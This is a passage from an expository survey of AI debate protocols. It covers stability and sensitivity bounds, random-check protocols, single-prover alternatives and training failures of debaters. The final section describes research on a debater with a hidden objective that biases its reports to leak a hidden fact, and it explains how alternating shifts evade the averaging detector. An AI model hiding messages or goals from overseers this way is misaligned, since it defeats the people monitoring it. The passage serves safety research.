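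The proof constructs this Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the construction can't serve as a training method. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and we would still have to find him through training.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion is true only if all ten subclaims are true, ρ is 10, and a 1% error in each subclaim can add up to a 10% error in the conclusion. Without a limit on ρ, a dishonest Bob could be slightly wrong about every subclaim and completely wrong about the conclusion, and Alice's bets would earn her too little.

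Unstable arguments lose on average even when they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but this excludes long mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and debate only the rest.

### How many papers Bob has to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the bets with random checks. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random catches a false statement with probability at least 17/66, or just over 1/4. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, one false statement is enough to make her wrong, and a random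 check finds it with probability only 1/50.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule for combining subclaims. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0. If reversing the answers to a set of subclaims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must sum to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all subclaims under these constraints.

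With 66 papers, it takes 17 reversals to change the majority, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough. The weights sum to 66/17, or about 3.9, and the sum is at most 4 whenever the share is two thirds. With 50 papers, a single reversal changes the majority, so each paper needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, reversing all her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, without having to know which answers are false.

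In the full protocol, the participants agree on a limit for ρ at the start. In each round Alice splits her claim and gives her answers, and Bob computes the sensitivity. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues with a subclaim that Bob picks at random according to the weights. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so about ρᵈ debates are needed to expose it. Checking everything would mean going through qᵈ subclaims at the lowest level. For q = 99 and d = 3 the numbers are:

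| How 99 subclaims support a claim | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 said to be true | 4 | 64 |
| Majority, with 50 said to be true | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 |

Running 293 debates with ρ = 4 exposes a false claim with 99% probability, while the whole tree requires 970,299 checks. If all the subclaims must be true, random checks don't reduce the work.

### One Bob for all opponents, or a new one for each

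Prover–estimator debate and Li and colleagues' block-sensitivity protocol accept arguments with the same kind of stability, but their guarantees differ in the order of the quantifiers. Prover–estimator debate guarantees that for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who can hold his own against it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg guarantee, after a model in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then replies. The block-sensitivity protocol guarantees that one strategy for Bob works against every Alice, and that an honest Alice wins against every Bob. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does.

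The difference matters in training because both debaters keep changing. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, the right strategy for Bob may change whenever Alice changes, whereas a Bob with a dominant strategy can keep using the same sampling rule. Prover–estimator debate also gives its guarantee only on average over a distribution of questions, so a well-trained Alice could still be wrong on a few of them. If the debaters repeat the block-sensitivity protocol often enough, it exposes a false answer to any particular question.

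### The limit for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible if human judgement is a black box. Suppose Bob and the judge work together, see the whole tree of subclaims and may ask m questions about human judgement. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, and the questions at the bottom of the tree all differ, some other possible set of human answers would reverse the conclusion but change the probability that Bob and the judge accept it by at most m/ρᵈ. This is because, with only m questions, they seldom check some of the answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed together.

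They therefore need at least 0.98ρᵈ questions to be right 99% of the time in both cases. For d = 3, that is 63 questions if ρ = 4 and 122,500 if ρ = 50. The count includes questions Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very little but Bob goes through the whole argument.

Interactive proofs for PSPACE avoid such limits because their verifier has access to a formula. The equivalent for debate would be reading the code behind human judgement. Li and colleagues consider this implausible but hope that some weaker assumption about human judgement will help.

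Stability may make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted prover is enough if changing up to a share ε of the human answers would not change the conclusion. In the simplest case, the number of human judgements the verifier needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. With 66 of 99 papers, up to 16 answers can change without changing the conclusion, so 1/ε is about 6.

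Chen and colleagues' protocol requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while debaters can introduce subclaims as they go along. But unstable arguments are an obstacle for both. If a conclusion depends on a million separate judgements all being right, a verifier who asks only a few questions cannot confirm it with a single prover's help.

### Learning what convinces the judge

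These theorems establish that good strategies exist, but debaters in training have to learn from the verdicts which arguments the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues showed that debaters can fail even in tiny examples.

Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and its answer is 0 or 1. Alice proposes an answer and chooses one of two arguments, and Bob replies with an answer. One of the arguments is sound, but Alice doesn't know which.

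| Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob names 0 | Verdict if Bob names 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | the true answer | the true answer |
| Weak | 0 | 1 |

If Bob always names the same answer as Alice, and Alice starts with a weak argument for a wrong answer, she wins every round and has no reason to change. She starts this way a quarter of the time, so the expected number of wrong answers over T rounds is at least T/4.

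A common training objective allows Bob to agree with Alice, although this seems foolish. If Bob only tries to minimise his worst-case losses, all his strategies are equally good, because he loses every round against a sound argument for the right answer. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided, which they call his regret. Bob's best strategy is then always to name the opposite of Alice's answer. Alice loses with every combination except the right one and tries 1.5 wrong combinations on average before she finds it.

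Minimising worst-case regret is not always enough either. In another example, Alice knows that the answer to every question on an infinite list is 0, but each question has its own sound argument, which she can only guess. One extra question has an unknown answer, and the judge always decides it correctly. On the list, Alice cannot avoid losing half her debates against a good Bob, so she can guess at random on the extra question too without raising her worst-case regret. If the extra question comes up in every round, half her answers are wrong, however long the training lasts.

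Two debaters who cooperate to give as few wrong answers as possible make at most one mistake in this example. An adversarial Alice who remembered the first verdict on the extra question would do just as well. So the example shows that debaters can fail under the training objective, but not that competition makes failure inevitable. Cooperation also works only if both debaters already want to give right answers, which is what debate was supposed to achieve.

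Even cooperative debaters can give more wrong answers when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose every question has the same unknown answer, and the judge decides correctly for three of the four possible pairs of arguments, with a different misleading pair for each question. The debaters can then keep their expected number of wrong answers below nine, however many questions there are. But if an average of k verdicts are also corrupted at random, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 1.5k expected wrong answers.

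On harder problems, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k, where d is the most mistakes the best deterministic learner makes with a perfect judge and k is the number of bad verdicts. A method based on majority votes keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16 × d × k. For d = 20 and k = 10, this limit is 3,200, which is no help over 1,000 rounds. Debaters never see the true answers, so they cannot check a suspicious verdict against them.

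### Right verdicts that carry a hidden message

Even if training succeeds and the right side wins, the winner can often choose among many good arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models how a debater could use this freedom. The debater's official task is to win, but it also has a hidden objective, which it pursues only as far as its chance of winning stays acceptable. For example, a debater might correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe but choose evidence suggesting that maintenance was neglected, even though nobody asked it about maintenance.

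They analysed the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and she shifts every report slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If K = 1 and the shifts are smaller than 1/2,400, her chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes.

Information about the fact still accumulates in the transcript, much as many tosses reveal that a coin is slightly biased. With shifts of size Δ over T rounds, and if the steps are not nearly certain either way, the information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the transcript resolves a fixed share of the uncertainty about the fact. For shifts close to 1/2,400, reaching that point takes on the order of six million rounds. A real debate between language models would be much shorter, but it would also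 give the debaters more room to choose and frame evidence than a single number does.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge either a single report or Alice's average deviation over the last W rounds. A window of 256 rounds is enough to detect a steady shift of 1/2,400. Alice's chance of winning is then at most 1/150 if she shifts her reports in this way and at least 3/5 if she is honest and right. Detecting a shift half as large takes a window four times as long, and the judge has to check all of it. The test also detects only shifts in a constant direction. If Alice alternated between shifting up and down in a pattern known to the reader, the average would stay near zero and the reader would still receive the message.
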